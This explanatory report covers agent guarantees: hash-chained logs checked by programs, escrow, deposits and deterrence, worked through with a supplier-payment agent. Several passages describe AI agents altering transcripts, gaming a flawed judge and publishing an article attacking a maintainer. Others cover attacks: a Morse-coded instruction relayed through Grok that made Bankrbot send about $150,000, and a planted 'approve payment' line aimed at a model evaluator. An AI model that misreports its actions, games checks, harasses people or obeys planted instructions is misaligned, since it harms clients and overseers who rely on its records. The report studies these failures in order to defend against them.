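*φ*(*T*; *θ*) = satisfied or violated

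For the supplier agent, *φ* would check every payment, and *θ* would contain the approved accounts and the limit of $1,000 per payment. The provider also chooses a payout (say $800) and puts a reserve (say $4,000) into a smart contract. The blockchain stores the payout and the hashes of *φ* and *θ*, so the provider can't quietly weaken the promise after a client has relied on it.

The prototype has programs for five kinds of promise. They cover permission for destructive actions, the scope of the agent's work, payments, recipients of data, and limits on the number, total amount or repetition of actions. A monthly cap on payments to new accounts would belong to the last kind.

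These programs check what the agent did, not why. In one incident that Hua and colleagues discuss, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a message in Morse code and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A program could have checked this payment against a rule using only the recipient and the amount. In another incident, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him. The log could show the article's text, but a program could not decide whether it was defamatory.

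### Keeping the record honest

The logging software sits at the point through which all tool calls pass, so one installation covers many tools. It works like this:

1. At the start of a session, the software creates a signing key. The provider registers the matching public key and the client's payout address on the blockchain.
2. Before each tool call, the software signs a hash of the tool's name and inputs and sends it to the client's computer. The call goes ahead only after the client's software has checked and stored this hash.
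3. After the call, the software adds the result to the log and sends the client a signed checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries so far and a hash that covers all of them.
4. Every ten entries or 30 seconds, by default, it also puts a hash on the blockchain for clients who don't keep their own checkpoints.
5. At the end of the session, it puts a hash of the whole log on the blockchain. The log itself stays with the provider.

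Each checkpoint builds on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*T*ₙ))

*T*ₙ is the latest entry, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means that the software joins the two values. If the provider changes the twelfth entry, the twelfth hash and all later ones change. The client can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log by keeping only the newest checkpoint. Without step 2, the provider could make a payment and never log it.

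Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims on Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. In two of them, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the log entry before any hash of it reached the blockchain. The client who had kept their own copy, a checkpoint, won the claim, and the one without a checkpoint lost. In the losing case, the blockchain worked correctly, but the log it protected was already false. The other 14 claims, including two about altered records, also ended as they should.

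With signed checkpoints, recording the agent's actions added less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and putting a session's hashes on a blockchain cost less than one cent in fees.

### From claim to payout

Suppose the client's bank statement shows a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. The client files a claim with its newest checkpoint and posts a bond, say $50, to discourage baseless claims. The smart contract sets aside $800 from the reserve. The provider then has three days to send the log and settings to the verifier, which compares them with the hashes, runs the program and reports the verdict.

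| What happens | The $800 goes to | The client's $50 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| The log matches the hashes and shows a breach | Client | Client |
| The log matches the hashes and shows no breach | Reserve | Provider |
| The provider sends no log within three days | Client | Client |
| The log doesn't match the hashes or the client's checkpoint | Client | Client |
| The verifier gives no verdict, and the client withdraws the claim after ten days | Reserve | Client |

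If the reserve runs out, later claims wait until somebody adds money. The client can also collect only once for each promise in a session, so if the agent pays three fraudsters in one session, the client still gets $800.

Clients have thirty days after a session ends to file a claim, or less if the provider withdrew the promise during the session. This is too short for supplier payments. A supplier that wasn't paid may wait weeks before sending a reminder, and by then the client's deadline may have passed.

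The provider also pays when its log is missing, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Zhao treats missing records differently. In a hypothetical case, a firm promises that a person approves certain emails before its agent sends them, but the firm loses one hour of the approval log when it moves its data. Zhao calls the verdict on an email from that hour undecidable, because the approval may have existed. Both approaches make sense for different purposes. A contract can reasonably make the provider pay for losing a log it had a duty to keep, while a public register of the provider's failures should list this as a lost log, not a proven breach.

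A dishonest client might try to cause a breach on purpose by sending the agent a forged invoice with the client's own account number. It could then get its money back through that account and claim $800 on top. Hua and colleagues would still pay the claim, because they hold that an agent should keep its promises whatever instructions someone plants in its inputs. That rule is fair for promises the provider can enforce outside the model, such as a list of permitted accounts, but it would be risky for a provider to back a promise with money when only the model's judgement protects it.

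### How many breaches the programs caught

Hua and colleagues tested the programs on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark from the previous section, a breach means a successful attack. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers and must follow company rules. In ClawsBench, agents do office tasks in simulated workplace software. For the last two, the researchers also had the agents' software log more information in a structured form, such as the customer's approval of an exact action.

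| Benchmark and model | Runs with a breach | Caught with original logs | Caught with added logging | False alarms, original logs | False alarms, added logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested | 7 of 97 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested | 9 of 97 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
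| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% of 298 | 7.4% of 298 |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of tests. AgentDojo supplies 427 of the 709 breaches, and most of its promises can be checked by comparing a recipient with a list, which is easy for a program. On the other two benchmarks together, the programs caught only 18% of breaches with the original logs and 59% with the added logging. The 79.8% in the last row reuses AgentDojo's original results. The AgentDojo results are the better guide for a payment agent with a list of approved accounts. An agent that also negotiates with suppliers or answers their questions is more like the customer-service agents.

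Most of the improvement on τ³-bench came from recording approvals properly. If an agent asks a customer in the chat whether to cancel a flight and the customer answers "sure, go ahead", a program can't reliably tell what the customer approved. After the researchers added a tool that recorded the customer's approval of the exact action, checks of promises that used these approvals found breaches in 136 runs. The programs still missed breaches in 81 runs, where finding them required judging whether the agent's statements to the customer were based on information from the customer or the tools.

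Free text also caused most of the false alarms. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The address wasn't on the list of permitted recipients, so the program reported a breach. The same could happen if the finance manager told the supplier agent in a chat to pay a new account but didn't add the account to the list. The provider could then lose $800 for following an instruction. Other false alarms came from rules that were stricter than their purpose required. One rule allowed at most three identical requests, to stop agents from getting stuck in a loop, so the program also flagged agents that had a good reason to reread a document.

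If breaches are rare, a program with a false alarm rate of around 7% will mostly flag sessions that contain no breach. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain one. At the rates with added logging, the program would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 73 sessions in which the agent had kept its promises. Honest clients wouldn't claim for payments they had approved, but a dishonest client could look for false alarms to claim on. The detection rates also don't show how many breaches would lead to a payout in practice, because the researchers ran the programs on every log, whereas a real client first has to suspect that something went wrong.

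### Who decided what counted as a breach

AgentDojo checks whether an attack succeeded. τ³-bench and ClawsBench don't check every company rule, so three AI models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) labelled each run, and the majority label was used. Two people then labelled a random sample of 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks and resolved their disagreements. Their labels matched the majority label on 27 of the 30 τ³-bench runs and 24 of the 30 ClawsBench runs.

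The two people found breaches in five of the 30 ClawsBench runs, and the models had recognised only one of these. The models could miss nearly all the breaches and still agree with the people on most runs, because most runs had no breach. Since the models missed breaches in this sample, the true number across the benchmark is probably higher than eight. Even if the eight labels are all correct, catching three of the eight breaches is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 9% and 76%. ClawsBench gives useful examples of badly worded rules, but almost no evidence of how well the method works.

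The labels for τ³-bench are more reliable, though the programs sometimes correctly reported a violation but flagged the wrong rule. With the original logs, they caught 49 runs, and in 44 of those they flagged at least one rule that the models had also marked. In the other five, the agent had broken some rule, but perhaps not the one for which a client would have received money.

### Records written by the accused

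All these results assume that the provider installs the logging software honestly and on every path the agent can use.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that a hash chain offers little protection if the software records something false. They changed the coding agent Aider so that it left the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed the check all 28 times. Records can also be wrong without dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected certain replies from the model and logged neither the replies nor the rejections, yet the logs looked complete.

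An arbitrator who reads an altered log carefully will often miss the alteration. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered logs to three AI models and a panel of people. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Another detected 85% of the alterations but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. The people detected 37% of the alterations.

Comparing the log with a second one worked far better. The researchers kept this second log outside the agent's software, and recorded in it everything that passed between the software and the model and every program the software ran. They set the comparison rules in advance. On a new set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check in this way.

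A second record is much less useful if the provider controls that one too. In the experiment, the company that supplied the model kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the second record exactly. The client could ask for access to such copies in its contract. The client's bank statement is already a good second record of payments, and the provider can't change it. The payee checks are harder to confirm, so the table above relies on the phone company's list of calls. Without that list, a provider could save the $300 and write "supplier called" in the log.

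The agent should not write the record of its actions, because its own account is weak evidence. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, such as what a tool call appeared to do.

### Other weaknesses

The log shows only what passes through a tool. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and perhaps the client's approval of it, but not what the script did, which might include a payment. The client should therefore require the agent to make payments only through a tool with separate fields for the account and the amount.

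The verifier also has to be honest and competent, because the smart contract pays out according to its verdict. Hua and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the log, that the log matches the hashes and that the right program produced the verdict from it. This would remove the need to trust the verifier, but a false log would still produce a false verdict.

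A dishonest provider can also empty its own reserve. It opens sessions under other names, makes the agent break the promise and claims the payouts before any real client does. With a reserve of $4,000 and payouts of $800, five claims would empty it. Hua and colleagues note that everyone can see the empty reserve, so the provider can do this only once before its reputation suffers. But that offers little protection if the provider can easily return under a new identity. A reserve that only one named client can claim from would solve the problem, although the provider would have to tie up more money.

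### The same procedure without a blockchain

A client and a provider who already have a contract can get most of this protection with ordinary tools:

1. The contract contains the promise, the program that checks it, the records that count as evidence and the size of the payout. Both parties sign a file with the program and settings, so neither can change them alone.
2. The provider's software sends the client signed receipts before and after each tool call, exactly as in steps 2 and 3 of the blockchain version.
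3. An independent company, such as an audit firm, receives each log entry as it arises and returns a signed, dated receipt. It keeps the entries confidential unless there is a dispute.
4. A bank or escrow agent holds the deposit.
5. If the client makes a claim, an arbitrator named in the contract compares the provider's log with the independent copy, the client's receipts and the bank statement, and then runs the program.
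6. The bank or escrow agent pays according to the arbitrator's decision.

The independent company protects the log from later changes, but it still gets the entries from the provider, so the bank statement and the phone company's list are needed to catch any that were false from the start.

Approvals also need a second record. In another part of Zhao's invented case, the agent's chat window logged an employee's "yes", but the company's separate approval system has no record of it. The promise required approval in that system, so the email broke the promise, even though the employee may have wanted the agent to send it. Likewise, the finance manager should approve new accounts in the client's own software, not in a chat with the agent.

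Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses should write the receipts themselves. When the supplier agent sends a payment instruction, the bank would sign a receipt, encrypt it so only the client could read it, and file it in a public log. The log doesn't need a blockchain, because independent witnesses sign its current state and would notice if somebody rewrote it. A provider couldn't forge a receipt without the bank's key. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond in tests. However, missing receipts are hard to notice, and a service could collude with the provider. Figuera also concedes that no services had adopted the system as of May 2026 and that they have little reason to. For bank payments, an ordinary bank statement already provides most of the same evidence.

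The parties can't leave these details to the law. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to keep logs automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An agent that pays invoices probably won't count as high-risk anyway.

A contract deadline of five working days would be fairer to the provider than three days, which may leave it with one working day to find its logs if the client files a claim on a Friday evening. The time limit for claims should run from the day the client could have noticed the missing payment rather than from the end of the agent's session.

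An arbitrator can also decide questions that a program can't. Suppose the provider did call the number listed in the supplier directory, but someone had copied that number from the fraudster's invoice. The log shows a call before the payment, so the program finds no breach. An arbitrator can consider whether the provider should have noticed that the number was new. Courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrator's decision, even against a foreign provider, under the New York Convention of 1958.

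A full hearing before the arbitrator could easily cost more than the $800 at stake. The contract could instead let the program decide first and allow either side to appeal to the arbitrator, who would decide from documents alone for a fixed fee. If the loser of the appeal pays the fee, neither side has much reason to appeal a clear result. For a promise such as "choose a good supplier", almost every case would need a person to decide it, so the client may do better to keep the final choice for itself.

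## Holding payment in escrow until the work is checked

A client that can prove a payee check was skipped may still lose its $500 fee if it paid in advance and the provider won't return the money. Escrow avoids this problem because a custodian holds the fee until somebody has checked the work. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues stress that this restrains both sides, since the provider can't take the money before it delivers and the client can't take it back without a valid reason to refuse the work.

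### The steps of an escrowed job

1. The client and the provider agree on the task, the fee, the custodian, the acceptance criteria, the deadlines and an evaluator, who will check the work.
2. The client pays the fee to the custodian. The provider starts once the custodian confirms that the money has arrived.
3. The provider delivers the work, with any records needed for the check.
4. The evaluator, who may be the client, compares the work with the criteria.
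5. The custodian pays the provider, refunds the client or divides the fee between them.

Both sides need to be sure the terms can't change after the money has moved. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) puts a hash of the whole offer into the client's payment authorisation. If anyone later alters a deadline or a refund rule, the hash no longer matches.

For the supplier agent, one job could be a month of payments. The deadlines for November might look like this:

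| Deadline | What should happen | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | The provider submits its log and call records | The custodian refunds the client |
| 10 December | The client accepts the work or names a criterion that the provider failed | The custodian pays the provider |
| 24 December | An arbitrator decides any dispute | A substitute named in the contract takes over |

The last column matters because either side may fail to respond. If the client's silence led to a refund, it could get a month's work for free by not answering emails. Under the rule in the table, a client whose finance manager is on holiday may pay for bad work, so the custodian should send a reminder a few days before the deadline.

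The custodian also has to hold the money long enough. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work through this for travel bookings, where a hotel holds a room until one time and the escrow holds the payment until another. If the escrow expires first, the hotel may confirm a room when the guest can already take the money back. Their remedy is a safety margin *M* between the two:

*latest delivery time* + *M* ≤ *expiry of the escrow*

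*M* covers the time needed to send the payment instruction, record it on the blockchain and make it final, plus any difference between the two clocks. The rule is sensible, though it comes from a draft design with no measured results, written by a company that would operate the system itself. When people check the work, the margin also has to cover inspection and disputes, so the supplier agent needs a margin of more than three weeks.

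### What the provider loses with the fee

Suppose the client has a 63.6% chance of finding out that the provider skipped the payee checks. This is the share of breaches that the checking programs in the previous section caught in the agents' original logs, and it serves only as an illustration here. Skipping the checks saves the provider $300 and costs it, on average:

0.636 × $500 = $318

Doing the checks is therefore just worthwhile. If the chance of detection fell below 60%, skipping them would pay.

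This small margin disappears if the evaluator sometimes wrongly reports a breach by an honest provider. The same programs reported a breach in 6.7% of the runs that had none. At that rate, a provider that does every check still loses $33.50 a month on average. Skipping the checks adds only $284.50 to its expected losses, less than the $300 it saves. A person should therefore review each reported breach before the provider loses its fee.

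Partial payment can weaken the incentive too. If a skipped check cost the provider only $200 of its fee, the expected loss would be about $127, and skipping the check would be cheaper than doing it. The contract should put the whole fee at risk for skipped checks and keep small deductions for small faults. For example, it seems fair to deduct $20 if the agent pays one invoice late and to release the other $480.

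The fee does far less to protect the $5,000 in entrusted funds. A provider that diverts this money loses at most its $500 fee, even if the client is certain to find out. Under the earlier cap of $1,000 a month on payments to new accounts, it could still take twice that fee. The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution may deter the provider, but the escrow won't. The escrow also doesn't cover the client's loss, because it returns only the $500 fee when $5,000 is gone.

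Hua and colleagues therefore rely on escrow alone only for jobs that risk just the fee. When the agent also handles the client's money, their Agentic Risk Standard adds an underwriter who promises to reimburse losses. They treat tax filing as a job that risks only the fee, although their introduction mentions the penalties and audits that a wrong tax return can cause. A refund of the preparer's fee doesn't cover those, so clients should ask what bad work could cost them, even if the agent never handles their money.

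Sometimes the entrusted funds can go into escrow as well. A custodian could hold the first payment to each new supplier for a day while the client confirms the account. The agent would no longer control that money, so the risk would be much smaller. This suits invoices that aren't urgent, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to trade at the current price.

### Why both sides have to trust somebody

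The client and the provider can't get the same protection just by changing how they exchange messages. An exchange is fair if an honest participant never gives up its item without getting the other one. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed in 1999 that this is impossible without a trusted third party. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, traces the reasoning back to a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi.

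A provider and a client who don't trust each other can't fairly swap a digital report for $500 just by sending messages to each other. One of those messages must give the client the complete report. If the provider sends it only after receiving the money, a dishonest provider can stop before sending it and keep the $500. If the provider sends it before being paid, the client can keep the report without paying.

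Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for networks in which messages arrive within a known time. Even with this guarantee, the participants need somebody they all trust from the start.

The argument assumes that each item is all or nothing and that nobody can take it back. Splitting the job into ten $50 parts leaves only one part at risk at a time, which is often good enough. Splitting helps less when most of the value lies in the last part, as with a program that doesn't run until it is finished.

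Pagnia and colleagues point out that one third party can hold the items while another checks them. A smart contract can therefore hold the payment, but someone else usually has to judge the work. The contract can hold $500, pay it out according to its rules, and check a file against a hash that both sides agreed on in advance. It can't assess the quality of a report, so both sides have to trust whoever does.

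An arbitrator doesn't need to be involved in every job. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" exchange of digital signatures in which a third party steps in only if someone cheats or their computer crashes. An escrow contract can work similarly, with the client normally approving the work and the arbitrator hearing only disputes.

### Escrow agents, marketplaces and cards

Several existing arrangements hold payment back or allow the client to recover it:

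| Arrangement | Where the money is during the check | Who triggers payment | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed escrow agent | In the escrow agent's account | The escrow agent, under the contract | An arbitrator or a court |
| Marketplace hold | With the marketplace | Usually the client, by accepting the work | The marketplace |
| Card authorisation, later capture | In the client's account, reserved | The seller | The banks, after capture |
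| Ordinary card payment | With the seller | The client, at purchase | The banks, through a chargeback |
| ERC-8183 | In a smart contract | The evaluator | Nobody |
| x402, main payment types | With the seller | The client's software, at purchase | Nobody |

A licensed escrow agent suits a large, single job. It normally follows the contract and doesn't assess the work, so if the parties disagree, it keeps the money until they settle or an arbitrator or court decides. Its charges and paperwork may be hard to justify for a payment of $500 a month. A marketplace can spread these costs over many jobs and already knows both sides. But it usually earns a commission on completed sales, which may make it reluctant to refund clients.

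Hotels and shops often authorise a card payment when the customer orders and capture it later. Authorising reserves the money at the bank, and capturing collects it. According to Shopify, the seller knows that the money is there, pays card fees only on what it captures, and can capture part of the amount or collect in stages. Unlike in escrow, the seller decides when to capture, so nobody independent checks the work first. Coinbase and Shopify brought the same procedure to blockchains in 2025 with their Commerce Payments Protocol. According to Base, the payer can take back whatever the seller hasn't captured by an agreed time. This protects a client if the provider disappears, but not if the payment is captured for bad work.

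With a chargeback, the seller receives the money at once, and the customer's bank can later take it back if, for example, the goods never arrived. Pagnia and colleagues note that many payments can be reversed only for a limited period, perhaps a few weeks, so a client that notices a problem late may have no remedy. If the client pays the supplier agent's $500 fee by card, it may be able to dispute the charge, but chargebacks don't apply to the bank transfers that the suppliers receive.

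### Disputed card purchases by agents

When an agent buys something with the client's card, a chargeback takes the money from the merchant, not from the agent's provider. This is fair if the merchant never delivered, and the same kind of dispute can arise whether a person or an agent placed the order. But the merchant loses unfairly if the agent misunderstood its client and the merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered.

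US law makes it difficult for the client in that second case to call the purchase unauthorised. The law defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by a person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A client that gave an agent its card to buy a tennis racket has authorised it to buy rackets, including ones the client dislikes. The client has a better case if the purchase was outside the agent's limits, although merchants may argue that the agent appeared to have permission. It is also unclear how courts will apply the definition to software, since it refers to a "person".

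The card networks have begun to collect evidence for such disputes. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish genuine shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records the limits that the customer signed. EigenCloud's *The Missing Layer in Agentic Payments* argues that neither makes a misbehaving agent pay. EigenCloud sells a competing product, but its criticism is fair on this point, because identifying an agent doesn't settle who pays for its mistake. Dispute rules also vary with the card, the country and the reason for the dispute. Before giving an agent a card, the client should ask its bank how it would handle an agent's mistaken purchase.

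### Job escrow on Ethereum

The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smart contract for escrowed jobs. The client creates a job, names an evaluator and a deadline, and locks the fee in the contract once the price is set. The provider submits a reference to its work, such as a hash, and the evaluator approves or rejects the work. The contract then pays the provider or refunds the client, and neither can appeal.

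The client can't withdraw the fee after locking it, which is meant to protect a provider that has started work. But the client may also name itself as evaluator. It can then receive a finished report, reject it and get its money back. A provider should refuse such a job unless the amount is small or it knows the client.

The client also benefits if the evaluator does nothing. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider submitted its work on time. The evaluator can still approve late work if nobody has claimed the refund yet, so the result may depend on who acts first. This rule is simple to program and prevents the money from staying locked forever. For the supplier agent, though, the rule in the earlier table is fairer, since the provider has done its part by submitting the records.

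The sample code that comes with the standard has a more serious fault, because it omits a check that the standard requires. The client is supposed to state the price it expects when it locks the fee, so that the provider can't raise the price at the last moment. Without this check, a provider could raise the price from $500 to $5,000 just before the client pays, and the contract would collect $5,000 if the client had permitted it to withdraw that much. The client can protect itself by permitting exactly $500. Whoever holds the administrator's key can also replace the sample contract's code, so the client has to trust that person too.

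*ERC-8183* includes an example for jobs that involve the client's own funds, such as exchanging one digital currency for another. Holding the fee in escrow does little to protect those funds. Suppose the client locks a $500 fee and hands over $5,000 to exchange. The provider has to deposit the exchanged money before it can submit the job. If it disappears with the $5,000 instead, the client gets only the $500 fee back when the deadline passes. If the evaluator rejects the result, the provider gets its deposit back, and no step in the example returns the client's $5,000.

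The contract also handles only one delivery per job. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer pointed out that this doesn't suit an investment that an agent opens now and closes later. The supplier agent would need a new job every month.

### Payments that are final at once

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for something through the same web request it uses to fetch it. An agent asks a server for some data, and the server replies with a price. The agent's software signs a payment and sends the request again, and the server returns the data. According to Coinbase, where x402 began, a payment settles in about a second.

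The two main payment types have no built-in escrow or dispute process. With "exact", the agent pays a fixed price. With "upto", it authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, so the client also has to trust the seller to measure that use correctly. Neither allows chargebacks, so a client that wants a refund has to persuade the seller to send a new payment.

Paying in advance is reasonable for a one-cent data request, because a dispute would cost far more than the data and the agent can stop using a bad seller. But paying the supplier agent's $500 monthly fee before the month starts would leave the client exposed.

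Developers can add escrow to x402 payments. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe an extension, x402r, that puts the payment into escrow and lets the parties choose an arbiter. Xiong and colleagues found x402 payments that went into a shared escrow contract, which later deducted fees for the platform and the evaluator and paid the provider the rest. A client that sees "x402" on a price list therefore has to find out whether the payment goes to the seller or into escrow.

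### Unclear criteria and unfair refusals

Pagnia and colleagues warned in the early days of online commerce that a promise such as "high performance" is too vague to verify. A precise criterion is easier to check, but worthless work may still meet it. In their example, a buyer's program checks a text for certain keywords, and a seller who knows them strings them together into a worthless text. For some criteria, a person has to read a random sample of the work, and the provider shouldn't know in advance which parts that person will read.

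A client may also refuse good work to avoid paying for it. With a digital report, the provider can send an encrypted copy and leave the key with the custodian, who releases it when the client pays. Someone both parties trust should check the report before the client pays, or the client may buy a key to a useless file. The provider should also be wary of running a checking program that the client wrote, because it could send the client the report and then declare that the report had failed. Running the program without an internet connection prevents the most obvious version of this trick.

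Encryption doesn't help the provider of the supplier agent, because nobody can take back a month of paid invoices. The contract can instead require the client to name the criterion it says the provider failed and produce evidence, and require the loser of the dispute to pay the arbitrator.

### Defects that appear after release

A supplier may not notice a missing payment until January, after the provider has received its November fee. The Commerce Payments Protocol allows refunds after capture, but somebody has to supply the money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues list among the risks that the seller's account may be empty, and they propose holding back part of the seller's earnings as a reserve.

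The client can do something similar by releasing $400 in December and keeping $100 in escrow until the end of January. This gives the provider a reason to correct errors that are found late, but $100 is far too little to deter it from skipping the checks. Holding back the whole fee for two months would be a stronger incentive, but the provider would then have to finance two months of work itself, and a small firm might charge more or turn the job down.

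### Evaluators that can be misled or bribed

Paying a person to check a $500 job can consume much of its value, so clients may want to use an AI model as the evaluator. But a dishonest provider can hide an instruction in the work the model has to read, such as "all criteria met, approve payment". Models also overlook faults without being tricked, as the three that labelled the office tasks in the previous section did. And providers can learn what a model tends to approve, just as the models that Wang, Du and colleagues trained learned to get high scores from a flawed judge.

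A checking program like those in the previous section would be a safer evaluator for the supplier agent. A model could search the remaining records for anything suspicious but would have no power to release the fee. If it were the same model the agent runs on, it might also make the same mistakes.

Whoever runs the evaluator can take a bribe. Suppose they earn 2% of a $500 fee, or $10. A provider that skipped $300 worth of checks can offer them $100 to approve the work and still save $200. The sample code for *ERC-8183* strengthens the incentive to approve bad work because it pays the evaluator only for approving a job. A flat payment for either verdict would be better.

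One participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggests that evaluators put up a deposit and that the system assign them partly at random, so that a client can't choose a friendly one. The deposit has to exceed the total an evaluator could gain from corruption before anyone notices, which is $1,000 if it accepts $100 on each of ten jobs. Somebody also has to find out that its verdicts were wrong. For a small job, the client could have a person recheck a few approved months at random and replace the evaluator if its verdicts were wrong.

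## Setting the deposit that is forfeited after a breach

Losing a $500 fee won't deter a provider from taking $5,000, so the client may also want a deposit, or stake. The provider should supply it, since there is little evidence that models respond to losses of their own. The stake should be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so large that honest providers turn the job down.

### The deterrence condition

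Suppose a provider can gain *G* by breaking its promise. Somebody detects the breach with probability *d*, and the provider then loses its stake *S*, its fee *F* and future business worth *V*. An honest provider ends up with

*F* + *V*

and one that cheats ends up, on average, with

*G* + (1 − *d*)(*F* + *V*) − *dS*

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

*d*(*S* + *F* + *V*) ≥ *G*

which means that the stake has to be at least

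*G*/*d* − *F* − *V*

The underlying idea comes from Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which people break the law when they expect to gain more than they would lose, on average, from punishment. If the client's chance of detecting a breach halves, the total penalty has to double to deter it equally well.

In the supplier example, *G* is the $5,000 in entrusted funds and *F* is the $500 fee. *V* is zero for a provider that plans to disappear or to come back under a new name. With a 63.6% chance of detection, the client needs the provider to stake about $7,362, nearly one and a half times the money at risk. If the client's bank caps payments to new accounts so that the provider can take only $1,000, the stake falls to about $1,072.

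| Chance of detection | Stake needed if the provider can take $5,000 | Stake needed if it can take $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,500 | $500 |
| 90% | $5,056 | $611 |
| 63.6% | $7,362 | $1,072 |
| 50% | $9,500 | $1,500 |
| 10% | $49,500 | $9,500 |

The 63.6% is only a placeholder. Hua and colleagues measured it on benchmark runs in which agents made mistakes or followed an attacker's planted instructions. A provider that steals on purpose can choose a method the checks are likely to miss, or leave the payment out of its log. But a client will eventually notice that $5,000 is gone, because its suppliers will complain. The client has to guess the real figure, and the bottom row of the table shows how much a wrong guess can cost.

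*G* must include everything the provider can take before anyone notices. If the client discovers November's theft only at the end of December, the provider can take $1,000 in each month. The stake then has to be about $2,145 if both months' fees are still in escrow, or about $2,645 if the provider has already received one of them.

A provider that the client can find and sue needs a smaller stake. If a court would make it return the $5,000 whenever somebody detects the theft, it already risks losing that amount, and a stake of about $2,362 is enough. Knowing who runs the agent can therefore reduce the deposit by up to $5,000 in this example, provided that the provider still has the money when the court rules.

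### Penalties for honest providers

Honest providers can lose their deposits too. The checking programs had a false alarm rate of 6.7%. If an honest provider lost its stake and fee at that rate, a $7,362 stake would cost it about $527 a month on average, more than the $500 it earns. With the $1,000 cap and the smaller stake, the expected loss is about $105 a month, still a fifth of the fee.

Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because a provider that may lose its deposit anyway gains less by being honest. If *p* is the chance of a mistaken penalty, the condition becomes

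(*d* − *p*)(*S* + *F* + *V*) ≥ *G*

and the two stakes rise to about $8,287 and $1,257. This makes the honest provider's expected losses higher again. A larger stake is therefore a poor remedy for an unreliable check. If a person reviewed every reported breach and brought mistaken penalties down to 1%, a stake of $1,072 would cost an honest provider only about $16 a month.

A small stake can deter carelessness. At these error rates, the fee alone was not quite enough to make the provider do its payee checks, which cost $300, but adding a $28 stake would be. The stake can be this small because the provider gains much less by skipping the checks than by stealing the client's money.

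The client shouldn't receive the whole stake after a theft. If it lost $5,000 and received $7,362, it would make a profit and might be tempted to provoke a breach or invent one. The contract could instead pay the client $5,000 and send the other $2,362 to a charity that both sides chose in advance, so the provider would still lose the full $7,362.

A deposit may also help clients choose between providers. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which people affected by an AI agent vote with contributions on whether it may keep running. The company that deploys the agent commits a bond, and people can take its size as a sign of the company's confidence, since a careful company expects to lose its bond less often. But a large bond can also mean the company is rich, and a fraudster may be willing to post $1,000 to get access to $5,000.

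### Reputation and identity resets

A calculation that ignores future business overstates the stake an established provider needs. A provider with hundreds of satisfied clients could lose a lot of future business in a scandal, but it also controls much more money that it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli) examines which effect is stronger.

In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the amount of evidence behind that score. A better reputation attracts more business. In each period, whoever controls the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal some of the money the agent handles. If they steal, they lose the stake and have to start again with a poor reputation.

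When reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

(*θ* − *k*)(1 − *β*) + *ak* > *f*

Here *θ* is the amount the agent can steal, *f* is its fee and *k* is its stake, each as a fraction of the money it handles. As before, *a* is the cost of locking up a dollar for one period, and *β* is the weight on next period's income. Without a stake, the condition simplifies to *θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*), which means the agent can steal more from each dollar now than it would ever earn in fees by continuing to handle the same amount honestly.

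The paper's basic settings are a 70% share that the agent can steal, a 6% fee and a cost of restarting equal to 5% of the most that any agent handles. Suppose that maximum is $100,000 per period, *β* is 0.9, and an agent that starts again gets only $1,000 of business per period. If reputations hardly change at all, the choice looks like this:

| | Well-known agent | Little-known agent |
|---|---|---|
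| Money handled per period | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of staying honest | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Amount it can steal | $70,000 | $14,000 |
| Cost of restarting | $5,000 | $5,000 |
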